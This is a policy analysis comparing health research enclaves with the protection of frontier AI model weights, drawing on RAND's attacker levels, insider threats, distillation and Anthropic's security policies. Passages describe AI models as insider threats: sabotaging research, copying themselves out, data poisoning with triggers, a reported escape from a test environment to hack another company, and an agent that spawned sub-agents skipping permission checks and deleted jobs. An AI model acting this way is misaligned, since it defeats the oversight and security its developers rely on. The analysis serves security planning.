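Hackers have stolen health data elsewhere, and official records describe how they did it in two large cases. One was at SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics. A government-appointed Committee of Inquiry reported in January 2019 that attackers had got into SingHealth's network by August 2017. In June and July 2018, they copied the personal details of almost 1.5 million patients and the outpatient medication records of about 160,000 of them.

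The attackers searched repeatedly for the records of the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong. The inquiry found that they had the characteristics of an advanced persistent threat, a type of group that often works for a state. Singapore's government did not publicly say who was behind the attack. The attackers had been in the network for about ten months when a database administrator noticed and stopped their strange queries.

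The other case was at Anthem, an American health insurer. In May 2019 the US Justice Department announced charges against two members of a hacking group based in China for stealing data on about 78.8 million people. According to the indictment, the group emailed employees links to malicious software, sometimes waited months before acting further, then copied the data into encrypted files and moved them to China. Prosecutors did not allege that the group worked for the Chinese government.

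Neither case involved a research enclave. SingHealth's attackers were after the records doctors use to treat patients, and Anthem's took the insurer's files on its members. Both datasets included names and official identity numbers, which would be useful for spying or fraud and which a health enclave normally removes. These thefts show that capable attackers target health organisations and can stay hidden for a long time, but they are much weaker evidence of how often anyone attacks enclaves.

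### How far the known cases can take us

On the face of it, the record supports the enclave designers' expectations. The people who exposed UK Biobank data were mostly careless researchers, and those who tried to sell the data seem to have misused somebody's legitimate access. None of the known cases here involves an intelligence service breaking into a research platform.

The theory behind those designs doesn't explain the Xianyu sellers well, though. The postgraduate and the temporary employee were not accredited, so they don't contradict Ritchie and Welpton's finding about accredited researchers. But the incentive Ritchie and Welpton relied on, future access to data, hardly applies here. A temporary employee who never registered has little future access to lose, and can put a registered colleague's access at risk instead.

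A bigger problem is that we mostly hear about thieves who reveal themselves. The Xianyu sellers advertised on a public website, which an intelligence service that copied the same tables would have no reason to do. UK Biobank's monitoring still missed the listings, and the independent risk expert thought the charity might never have known about them without the tip-off.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that states have not stolen data from research platforms. If they had stolen data from ten platforms, and each theft had a 5% chance of coming to light, there would still be about a 60% chance that none had. The 5% is invented, but nobody has a much better number, and the ten months at SingHealth suggest that the real chance could be low for a careful attacker. A clean record would be stronger evidence if platforms regularly hired skilled people to attack them and published how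 often staff noticed.

States may also have had an easier way to get the data. The British security service MI5 had warned that intelligence agencies might tell Chinese research teams to do work for them, according to a *Guardian* report cited in pharmaphorum's *UK Biobank responds to fears over Chinese access to NHS data*. Such a team could apply to UK Biobank openly and, until 2024, could have downloaded most of the data if the charity approved it, so it would have had little reason to hack the platform. There is no evidence that this happened at the hospitals in the Xianyu case, and a spy would have little reason to sell the data on a consumer website. Murray also told Parliament that Yale's accreditation had been suspended over a data breach, so careless or dishonest handling was not limited to China.

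UK Biobank is also a weak test of a full TRE, because its platform lacked the output check that most TREs treat as essential. In OpenSAFELY, the sellers would not have seen any patient records to alter, and two people would have checked each file before its release. Those controls would probably have stopped someone who logged in as a colleague and disguised a data table as a research result. The Xianyu listings and GitHub accidents don't show how well these controls would work against a thief who had planned for them.

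## Who would steal frontier model weights, and with what means?

Designers of health data enclaves seldom said how well funded or skilled an attacker they expected. People who work on protecting weights have standard terms for this, most of them from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND divided possible thieves into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and asked experts how each might reach the weights and how likely each was to succeed.

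The researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The interviewees sometimes disagreed sharply, and not all of them support everything in the finished report.

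### From hobbyists to top-priority state operations

| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking tools | Lone professionals, or skilled groups that aren't trying very hard |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
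| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State access built up over decades | A handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

These levels describe single operations, so the same intelligence agency can operate at more than one level. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for very few targets. An AI company therefore has to judge how badly a state wants its weights as well as how capable the state is.

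Each level of attacker has a matching security level. A system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 operation but might not stop an OC4 one. RAND suggests minimum measures for each level as a starting point for security teams, not a certification standard. Serious measures against insiders start at SL3, and insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system that has only reached SL2.

NIH requires people who use its genetic and health data to comply with NIST SP 800-171. That is one of the many measures an organisation would need to reach SL3, the level meant to protect against criminal gangs and insiders. The requirement is respectable for patient data, but there are two levels above SL3.

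### Where a health enclave would come on this scale

Arenas and colleagues described the attackers expected at the Turing Institute's Tier 3, the level for most personal data, five years before the OC scale was available, so the last column below is an interpretation, not a ranking by either group.

| Attacker | Does Tier 3 plan for them? | Nearest OC level (interpretation) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, pressure groups, investigative journalists | Yes | OC1 or OC2 |
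| Competent individual hackers | Yes | OC2 |
| Most criminals and criminal groups | Yes | OC2 and the weaker end of OC3 |
| Highly capable organised crime | No | OC3 |
| Hostile member of the project team | Not as a significant risk | OC3, or higher if a state sent them |
| States | No | OC4 and OC5 |

Tier 3 seems designed for attackers at OC2 or slightly above. An OC5 operation could have 1,000 times as many people and 100,000 times as much money as an OC2 one. The scale fits journalists badly because it mostly measures staff and budgets, which a journalist with one very good source doesn't need.

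The two schemes differ most in where they place insiders. The Turing scheme puts hostile team members in Tier 4 with states, whereas RAND puts insiders with criminal gangs, one level below ordinary state operations. The assets being protected may explain part of this difference. Few people would bribe a doctoral student for a table of blood-pressure readings, although the Xianyu listings suggest that someone might try to sell such data.

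### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 attack routes in nine categories:

- **Running unauthorised code** (four routes), for instance through a software flaw that the supplier doesn't know about
- **Compromising credentials** (four), such as tricking someone into giving away a password
- **Undermining the access control system** (four), perhaps with a backdoor in a security product
- **Bypassing the main security system** (three), for example by finding a less well-protected copy of the weights
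- **AI-specific attacks** (five), including prompts that make a model run code
- **Unusual access to data or networks** (three), such as wiretaps
- **Physical access** (seven), from planting a small device to a military takeover
- **Supply chain attacks** (three), through equipment, software or suppliers that the company relies on
- **Human intelligence** (five), such as bribes and extortion.

The researchers included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it in a real attack on a digital system. The vast majority of the included routes met this criterion. They included the few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely to emerge, or because several experts said they had been used in secret.

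The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each level of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. The scores assume the target is an average technology company with only standard security, roughly SL1. An attempt counts as successful if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The scores therefore don't estimate how likely a state is to steal the weights of a well-defended company.

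RAND counts eight routes that score 1 for everyone up to OC3 but higher for states. Its table of scores actually contains nine:

- putting a deliberate backdoor into an access control product
- model extraction, which means working out a model's weights by querying it
- side-channel attacks, which pick up signals that leak from equipment
- getting past physical access controls
- breaking into protected hardware
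- an armed break-in
- a military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5
- getting an agent hired
- using leverage over the organisation itself.

States would usually work differently from what this list may suggest, because an intelligence service that can get in with a convincing email has little reason to send soldiers. On most of the other 29 routes, states do the same things as criminals, with better odds. Social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, scores 5 for both, and even an amateur has about an even chance of succeeding with it against an ordinary company.

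A score of 1 is not very reassuring either. If ten criminal groups each had an independent 10% chance of success with a route that scores 1, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. The 10% figure is illustrative, but RAND makes the same general point about repeated attempts.

The scores are rough averages of experts' comments, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely about physical break-ins, supply chains and human intelligence. They also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers that matter most to a frontier developer.

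RAND gives several reasons to think the scores may be too low. States reuse tools they have already paid for, so another operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. Many of the national security experts also said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. There is still fair reason to doubt the exact scores, because security specialists earn their living from threats and outsiders can't check secret evidence. That objection is weaker against the list of routes, since most of them have documented examples.

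### What the top attacker wants

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* keeps the OC5 description almost unchanged for its main adversary in 2026. This adversary has about 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades. The existing access may matter more than the money, because a newcomer with $1 billion could hire good hackers fairly quickly but could not buy decades of preparation. A state may already have a way into a supplier before the AI company signs its first contract with that supplier.

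The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group includes security engineers from frontier AI companies, thinks spending a billion dollars on one theft is most likely to be justified when the target is a company close to automating AI research. A state with a copy of that company's model could use it to speed up its own AI development. The Task Force expects the value of such models to come increasingly from research inside the company and less from serving customers.

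A state might also use sabotage instead of theft, to stop a rival from having such a model. The standard therefore aims to keep models accurate and available as well as secret. It also covers the research and software behind them, because an adversary could use these to build something comparable. RAND focuses more narrowly on the theft or imitation of weights, and mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state that wants to stay hidden. A company would have a much harder time if its own government were prepared to use state power against it.

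### When the spy is an employee

The threats from insiders, intruders and states overlap, because a state can turn an employee into an insider and an intruder can pass for one.

RAND put insiders and criminal gangs together in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although some of the measures differ. An insider acting alone has far less money and expertise than a gang but already has access that the gang would have to gain. A state can recruit that insider and supply the money and expertise. Monitoring that stops a disgruntled employee acting alone could therefore fail if a foreign intelligence service gave the same employee software and instructions from 100 specialists.

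The state has three obvious ways to get such a person:

- **Bribe someone.** This scores 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5, so criminals are also quite good at it.
- **Coerce someone.** Extortion has exactly the same scores, and it could work on an employee who is loyal to the company and has no interest in money.
- **Place someone.** Getting an agent hired scores 1 for criminals, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. States can afford to wait while a promising graduate builds a career.

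An intruder who logs in with a stolen password looks like an employee. Similarly, the people who reportedly used colleagues' accounts at UK Biobank would have looked like approved researchers in the access records. Many precautions against insiders therefore also work against outsiders who pose as them. For example, reducing the number of people with access to the weights leaves fewer people to bribe and fewer passwords to steal.

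The interviewees generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Security specialists took a similar view in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect the techniques behind AI models. Twenty experts contributed to a workshop in May 2025 and consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning the gathering of secrets through people, as the most serious kind of threat. The researchers listed seduction and former employees among the routes. They also found that careless conversations and conference talks could give away a valuable idea. This applies less to weights, because a frontier model has far too many for anyone to pass on in conversation.

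The 38 routes also include "organizationally approved access", which scores 2 for criminals, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. An enclave for outside researchers would exist to give people this access. Each new approval would add someone a state could recruit, and the developer would usually know less about a visiting academic than about its own staff. Better research may still justify the added risk, but the developer should take that risk into account.

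### AI models as insiders

An AI model used inside a company may also act as an insider. AI developers increasingly use models for research and give them access to code and computers. A model might misbehave because its training was flawed or someone tampered with it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company's systems as a distinct insider threat. According to the standard, defences against states would cover much of this risk, and the current version has no measures aimed specifically at such models.

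Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe two less dramatic risks that security staff at frontier companies had identified as growing concerns. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might show employees material they have no permission to see. An attacker might poison a model's training data so that the model later collects secrets or sends them out when triggered.

There is some evidence that models can escape their developers' environments. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, July 2026) reported that OpenAI was investigating an incident in which its AI systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. OpenAI's weights were not stolen, but the incident makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a model could be the intruder. A developer that plans only for human attackers would miss this threat.

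Health enclaves offer few useful safeguards against this kind of insider. Contracts and the threat of a ban would not obviously deter a model, which has no career or university standing to lose. Protection would depend almost entirely on technical limits on what the model can reach and send out.

### What thieves have actually taken

RAND wrote in 2024 that the weights of at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly. One was Meta's LLaMA, which reached the public after Meta sent it to approved researchers. The other came from Mistral, a French AI company whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both models are far less capable than today's, so the leaks matter mainly because nobody could undo them.

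There seems to have been no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights since the start of 2025 but, as with the health platforms, a theft might never become known.

The best-known prosecution concerns AI secrets other than model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing in 2022, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him. According to trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. In 2023 he founded an AI company in China while still working for Google. That December he downloaded the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned.

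The material included chip designs and described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. It would have helped someone build a similar data centre. But the case did not involve a copy of a model, and it provides little evidence of how easily Ding could have taken one.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions and upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The espionage charges required proof that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found too little evidence of either. Each trade secrets count carries up to ten years in prison.

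In October the US State Department sanctioned Ding's company, a Chinese investment firm called MiraclePlus and three entities connected with the firm. The department accused them of taking part in the theft or supporting it. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing the conviction.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This counts against the idea that an intelligence service planned it. It is also worrying, because a feeble thief still took thousands of pages from one of the world's largest technology companies over about a year. A careful thief with professional help would presumably have done better.

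The case also shows why a security team has to stop files from leaving without waiting to find out whether an insider works for a state. Ding had applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government and told investors about China's national AI policy, but this did not prove espionage. Courts need to establish whom a thief meant to help before they convict anyone of spying.

### Distillation is a different problem

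Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects another model's answers and trains its own model on them. The resulting model has different weights and is usually an imperfect imitation. Distillation is a legitimate research technique, but companies that sell access to frontier models often forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

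The US government made its most detailed accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory issued in September by the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

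According to the agencies, the companies got round restrictions on Chinese users by sending requests through resellers and grey-market proxies called "transfer stations", buying premium subscriptions in bulk to share among developers, and switching automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They also tried to extract the models' written reasoning, which can be more useful for training another model than the answers alone.

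In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both were released after that period. This looks like a mistake about dates and doesn't undermine the general accusation, though it is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single entry.

RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes because a good enough imitation could give an attacker much of what the weights would. In 2024 its experts scored distillation at 2 for OC3 and OC4, and 3 for OC5, with a warning that this could change very quickly. If the agencies are even roughly right, those scores now look too low.

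An enclave around the weights would not stop distillation, because the distillers use the same service as paying customers. The campaigns show that well-funded companies want these models' abilities and will go to some trouble to disguise how they get them, but not that any of the six has tried to steal weights. A company that can get most of what it needs by distilling through subscriptions might be less tempted to steal weights, which is a much riskier crime.

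The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and that the companies subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation. An honest safety tester who opens an account and sends 50,000 prompts in a weekend could look very much like a distiller, and might then publish findings about answers the company had deliberately made worse. An enclave would at least avoid this problem, because the company would know who was asking and why.

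## Which thieves do AI developers plan for?

If distillation makes stealing weights less tempting, blocking distillation should make theft more tempting. Anthropic gives this as one reason its weights are getting harder to protect, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the report the company published that month. Anthropic also expects AI to improve attackers' abilities faster than defences improve, and each new computing site gives thieves another place to attack.

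The company is fairly open about which of these thieves it does not claim to stop.

### Anthropic's list

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under it, the company gives its more capable models a set of protections called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic says ASL-3 should protect weights against most attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and "unsophisticated insiders". It puts three groups out of scope:

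- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with new hacking techniques or a compromised employee
- about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build attacks on software flaws nobody else knows about
- "sophisticated insiders".

"Sophisticated" here refers to access rather than skill. It covers any insider who has standing access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. A researcher with no hacking skills who can ask to work on the weights would therefore count as sophisticated, while a skilled hacker on the staff who can't get access would not. Read literally, the definition might also cover some people at the cloud companies that run the models, though Anthropic may not intend that.

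The exclusion therefore covers the people who would find theft easiest. Anthropic has controls that would hinder them, though it doesn't claim these would be enough. For example, a second employee has to approve any request for access to weights, and people with powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour.

The February report is less clear about states. One passage excludes only state programmes that single out Anthropic, which suggests that ASL-3 should withstand a state campaign that uses the same method against thousands of companies. Another passage says the protections are for non-state attackers. The inconsistency probably matters little in practice, since a state that badly wanted a frontier model would single out its developer.

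*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts that Anthropic again left states and sophisticated insiders out of the thieves it plans for, and said that no frontier developer could currently stop them. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought this was not good enough, because the company now has an internal model to protect that is somewhat more capable than any it has released.

### Why Anthropic excluded more insiders

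Until May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic explicitly excluded from the threats ASL-3 covers were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. That month, it widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why.

ASL-3 was partly a response to the risk that a model would help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. In Anthropic's scenario, large numbers of people would use a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought they were more likely to do this through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's refusals, than through theft. It also thought employees added little to the risk, because few of them could steal the weights. The other main risk in the policy was an AI system sabotaging the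 company from inside, which generally doesn't require theft.

This is a reasonable argument about how an amateur might get help with a weapon, but it has a gap even there, because more people may be able to use a stolen file than could have stolen it. After LLaMA leaked, for example, anyone with BitTorrent could download it.

The argument is weaker still for a state that wants a frontier model to speed up its own AI research. The SL5 Task Force thinks this motive could justify a billion-dollar operation. Such a state needs only one copy of the model and one employee to provide it. Anthropic's 2025 reasoning concerned the harms that had triggered ASL-3 and was not meant to cover this case.

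### What Anthropic recommends for everyone

The first version of the policy, in 2023, was stricter in form. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, separating its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

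The industry recommendations cover much stronger thieves than ASL-3 does. Anthropic says that once AI can automate the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that theft of its weights, even by a leading state, won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. The developer should also be able to restrain malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive.

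Anthropic thinks this would probably take security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". That is a little puzzling, because SL4 covers ordinary state operations, and stealing a model that automates AI research could well be a top-priority one. The policy does say that developers should adjust their security to the strongest plausible attacker. But it exempts attackers bound by a credible safety regime, who would not need to count as threats to each other's weights. This exemption assumes a good deal of trust between rivals.

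Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations alone. For that stage, it plans to research defences against the best-resourced attackers, keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

In its safety roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to finish "a strong majority" of the improvements listed in its main company-wide security programme by 1 July 2027. If both dates hold, a top-priority state operation to steal the models could be worthwhile several months before Anthropic meets that security target.

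Anthropic has also delayed research on stronger defences. In May, it postponed the first phase of a small-scale trial of extreme security so that staff could work on the general programme, according to its archived *Previous goals*. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much such security would slow people down, but had put off the physical security planned for them.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European code

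Like Anthropic, other developers have aimed below the top of RAND's scale. Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of model weights, criticised two of Anthropic's competitors in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 does not reliably stop criminal gangs or insiders. Nevo also found that OpenAI's framework committed it to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

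Both criticisms concern the second versions of the companies' frameworks, from 2025. They are good evidence of what the companies were willing to promise then, but weak evidence of the companies' security practices in late 2026. A company can also have better security than it promises, especially if it had a large security team long before it had a frontier model.

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, each developer should set a "security goal" specifying which attackers its defences should stop. The goal has to include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do.

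SATRE makes this kind of exercise optional, so the Code is stricter for AI developers on this point than SATRE is for health enclaves. But the Code does not list states by name, so a developer would have to include a state only if it expected that state to attack. Insiders are harder to leave out, because a developer that excluded every employee with access to the weights would have trouble explaining how its goal covered insiders.

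### How secure are the developers really?

An adversary model describes the attackers a company hopes to stop, but the company's actual security may be weaker or stronger than that. Outsiders have published few estimates of how secure frontier developers are in practice. One comes from a May 2025 talk by Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Researchers at some companies still kept weights on their own laptops, though Thiergart expected this to become less common.

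Thiergart said this was a personal estimate and that no developer had published its level. The estimate is a year and a half old and comes from someone who was campaigning for stronger security, but the Task Force works with people from these companies, so it is probably better than an outsider's guess. The laptops resemble the data release model that British health research was already moving away from.

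*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* provides more recent evidence, describing two of the company's own mistakes. In one, in April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, and they never had access to any weights. But the contractors resembled the temporary employee at Tongji Hospital more than the foreign intelligence services at the top of RAND's scale.

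In the other case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and neither the employee's use of AI nor the new agents were monitored. Anthropic found out because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was accidental but has no monitoring records to confirm this. A thief would presumably have been more careful to avoid causing damage.

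Both incidents show that a developer can have gaps that attackers much less capable than those it has ruled out could exploit. UK Biobank had a similar gap when its platform let people export altered records without a check. Neither incident shows what security level Anthropic has reached.

### Who can check?

Outsiders cannot check much of this. The August report lists ten controls on weights, but the public version omits the caveats on six of them and does not indicate which six. This is fair, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves, but it leaves readers unable to tell which controls have weaknesses. Dundee's health enclave, by contrast, admitted to gaps in its staffing in a published self-assessment.

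The Responsible Scaling Policy provides for some outside review. Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version of a risk report if the report covers models that can automate AI research and important information has been redacted from it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review, but it had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi. A third party checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but this does not establish whether the security works.

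Reviewers can be quite critical when they get access. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed part of the February report and concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that a staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. But that review was about AI research and did not test the protection of weights. The policy calls for reviewers who understand evaluations of dangerous AI, which is a different skill from breaking into a data centre. Anthropic can, however, divide a report among several specialists.

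Other industries have had to make security claims checkable too. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that these systems depended on a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied and more had gaps in their security.

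Anthropic writes its own requirements, chooses its reviewers with the Trust's approval, and faces no outside penalty under the policy if it misses a target on its roadmap.

Mitch and colleagues sketched three possible systems for AI:

| System | Who checks, and how | Expected security |
|---|---|---|
| Legal standards for high-risk developers | Government inspectors and government hackers, plus audits and protection for whistleblowers | High |
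| Approval to sell to the federal government | An independent assessor, with regular scans for weaknesses | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | An independent assessor, with regular scans for weaknesses | Medium-low |

Only the first option explicitly aims to protect against states, and only the first has the government try to break in. It would also cost developers the most. The researchers' fourth option, voluntary cooperation with the government, ranked lowest for security because each company would still choose its own practices.

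Government testers matter most at the top of the scale. Nevo wants American intelligence and military agencies to attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and the logins of real insiders. Commercial testers can't imitate all of this, so a company that claims to resist the best intelligence services may need an intelligence service to test that claim.

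### Are health enclaves further from AI developers or from spies?

If AI developers, like health enclaves, leave the most capable states out of scope, the two might be closer to each other in security than either is to what stopping those states would require. The table helps check this, at least for Anthropic, by comparing the stated attackers for its ASL-3 standard with those for Tier 3 of the Turing Institute's scheme, the level for most personal data.

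| Attacker | Turing Institute's Tier 3 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists | In scope | In scope |
| Criminal groups | Most in scope, but not highly capable ones | In scope, except about ten groups with a state's resources or backing |
| Corporate spies | Not listed | In scope |
| Hostile insiders with access | Not a significant risk until Tier 4 | Out of scope |
| States | Out of scope | Out of scope if they target Anthropic |

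The two lists of attackers are broadly similar. Both group hostile insiders with state attackers, which RAND's scale does not. The main difference is that Anthropic expects more capable criminals.

RAND's figures for attackers' budgets allow a rough comparison. Tier 3's expected attackers, at around OC2, have up to $10,000. The outsiders that ASL-3 covers are closer to OC3, with up to $1 million, and an OC5 operation has up to $1 billion. By this measure, Anthropic plans for thieves with about 100 times as much money as those the enclave expects, and the strongest attackers have 1,000 times as much as the thieves Anthropic plans for. So the claim holds for a developer that plans for OC3.

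The comparison with health enclaves stops holding if the developer reaches SL4. An OC4 operation has up to $10 million. That is 1,000 times the enclave attacker's budget and a hundredth of the strongest attacker's. A developer at SL4 would be closer to resisting the best spies than to resembling a health enclave. If Thiergart was right that a few companies had started on SL4 in 2025, one of them may have reached it by now.

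Budgets are also a crude way to compare defences. Anthropic allows only approved software on employees' devices and limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, and SATRE requires nothing as strict. The comparison here covers only which attackers each side plans for, so it does not show that an ordinary health enclave is nearly as secure as Anthropic.

For a developer at around SL3, the risk that a top intelligence service could break into an enclave is a weaker objection if the same service could already break into the developer. The risk from insiders becomes a stronger objection. An outside researcher who could request access to systems that process weights would fit Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider, so each approval could add someone to a group that the company's security does not claim to cover.

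## How do model weights differ from patient records as something to steal?

RAND's budget figures describe what different thieves can afford, but their actual spending would depend on what they expect to gain. A frontier model could be worth thousands of times as much to a thief as a table of patient records, though it is also much harder to exfiltrate.

### What a theft is worth

*How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) treats theft as a business decision. In the simplest version of this approach, a thief who values the prize at V and succeeds with probability p gains pV on average, so a sensible thief spends at most pV.

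A thief with a 10% chance of stealing a model worth $1 billion to them can spend up to $100 million on the attempt before expecting to lose money. For a health dataset worth $50,000 and a 50% chance of success, the limit is $25,000. These numbers are illustrative, but they could be badly wrong and the limit would still be higher for the model. If the model were worth $100 million and the chance of success were 1%, the limit would be $1 million, 40 times the limit for the dataset.

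On RAND's scale, $25,000 is more than an OC2 attacker has and a small fraction of what an OC3 gang can raise. An OC4 operation with a $10 million budget would need only a 1% chance of success to break even on the $1 billion model. An OC5 operation that spent its full $1 billion budget and had a 10% chance of success would break even only if the model were worth $10 billion, which helps explain why the SL5 Task Force expects such operations mainly against companies close to automating AI research.

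Schechter and Smith also subtract the punishment the thief expects. If the dataset thief has a 10% chance of conviction and would find the punishment as bad as losing $100,000, the $25,000 limit falls to $15,000. But they point out that the expected punishment may be zero if the thief is in another country. So punishment should deter a postgraduate at the hospital that holds the data much more than a foreign intelligence service.

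Datasets that are each worth little can still attract expensive attacks, because a thief who finds a flaw in widely used software can rob one organisation after another until somebody notices. If each theft brought in $25,000 and had a 10% chance of exposing the flaw, the thief could expect about ten thefts, making the flaw worth about $250,000, leaving punishment aside. Health enclaves that run the same software should therefore consider the combined value of their data. Frontier developers have less need of this calculation, because each of them is worth attacking alone.

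### Why a state's valuation is not a market price

The Xianyu sellers needed buyers, so their data were worth whatever someone on a consumer website would pay. A state that steals a model has no plans to sell it, so the model's value to the state depends on what the state could do with it and how else it could get the same abilities.

Training costs give a rough idea of what stolen weights are worth to a state. In 2024 RAND cited reports that the computing for GPT-4 had cost $78 million and that Google's Gemini Ultra had cost nearly $200 million, and both models are now old. These figures could be far too low for a state that lacks the chips or engineers to train such a model at any price, and too high for one whose own companies will catch up in a few months. The state may also gain because a rival loses its lead. Schechter and Smith treat competitors separately from ordinary thieves because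 competitors benefit from the victim's losses as well as from what they steal.

A developer can therefore use the break-even calculation to think about criminals, but it can't look up the value V that a foreign government places on the weights. A state's costs are also uncertain, because states reuse their hacking tools.

States may want health data too, particularly genomes. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US congressional commission, classed biological data, including human data, with other national assets. Its 2025 final report, quoted in War on the Rocks, predicted that dominance in biotechnology would "hinge on who controls the most complete, accurate, and secure biological datasets". The commission was arguing for American investment, so this is evidence that governments value such data, but not that any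 of them has stolen it from an enclave. Still, $50,000 might be a reasonable guess for a criminal's table of diagnoses but far too low for a national genetic database.

### Taking the names off

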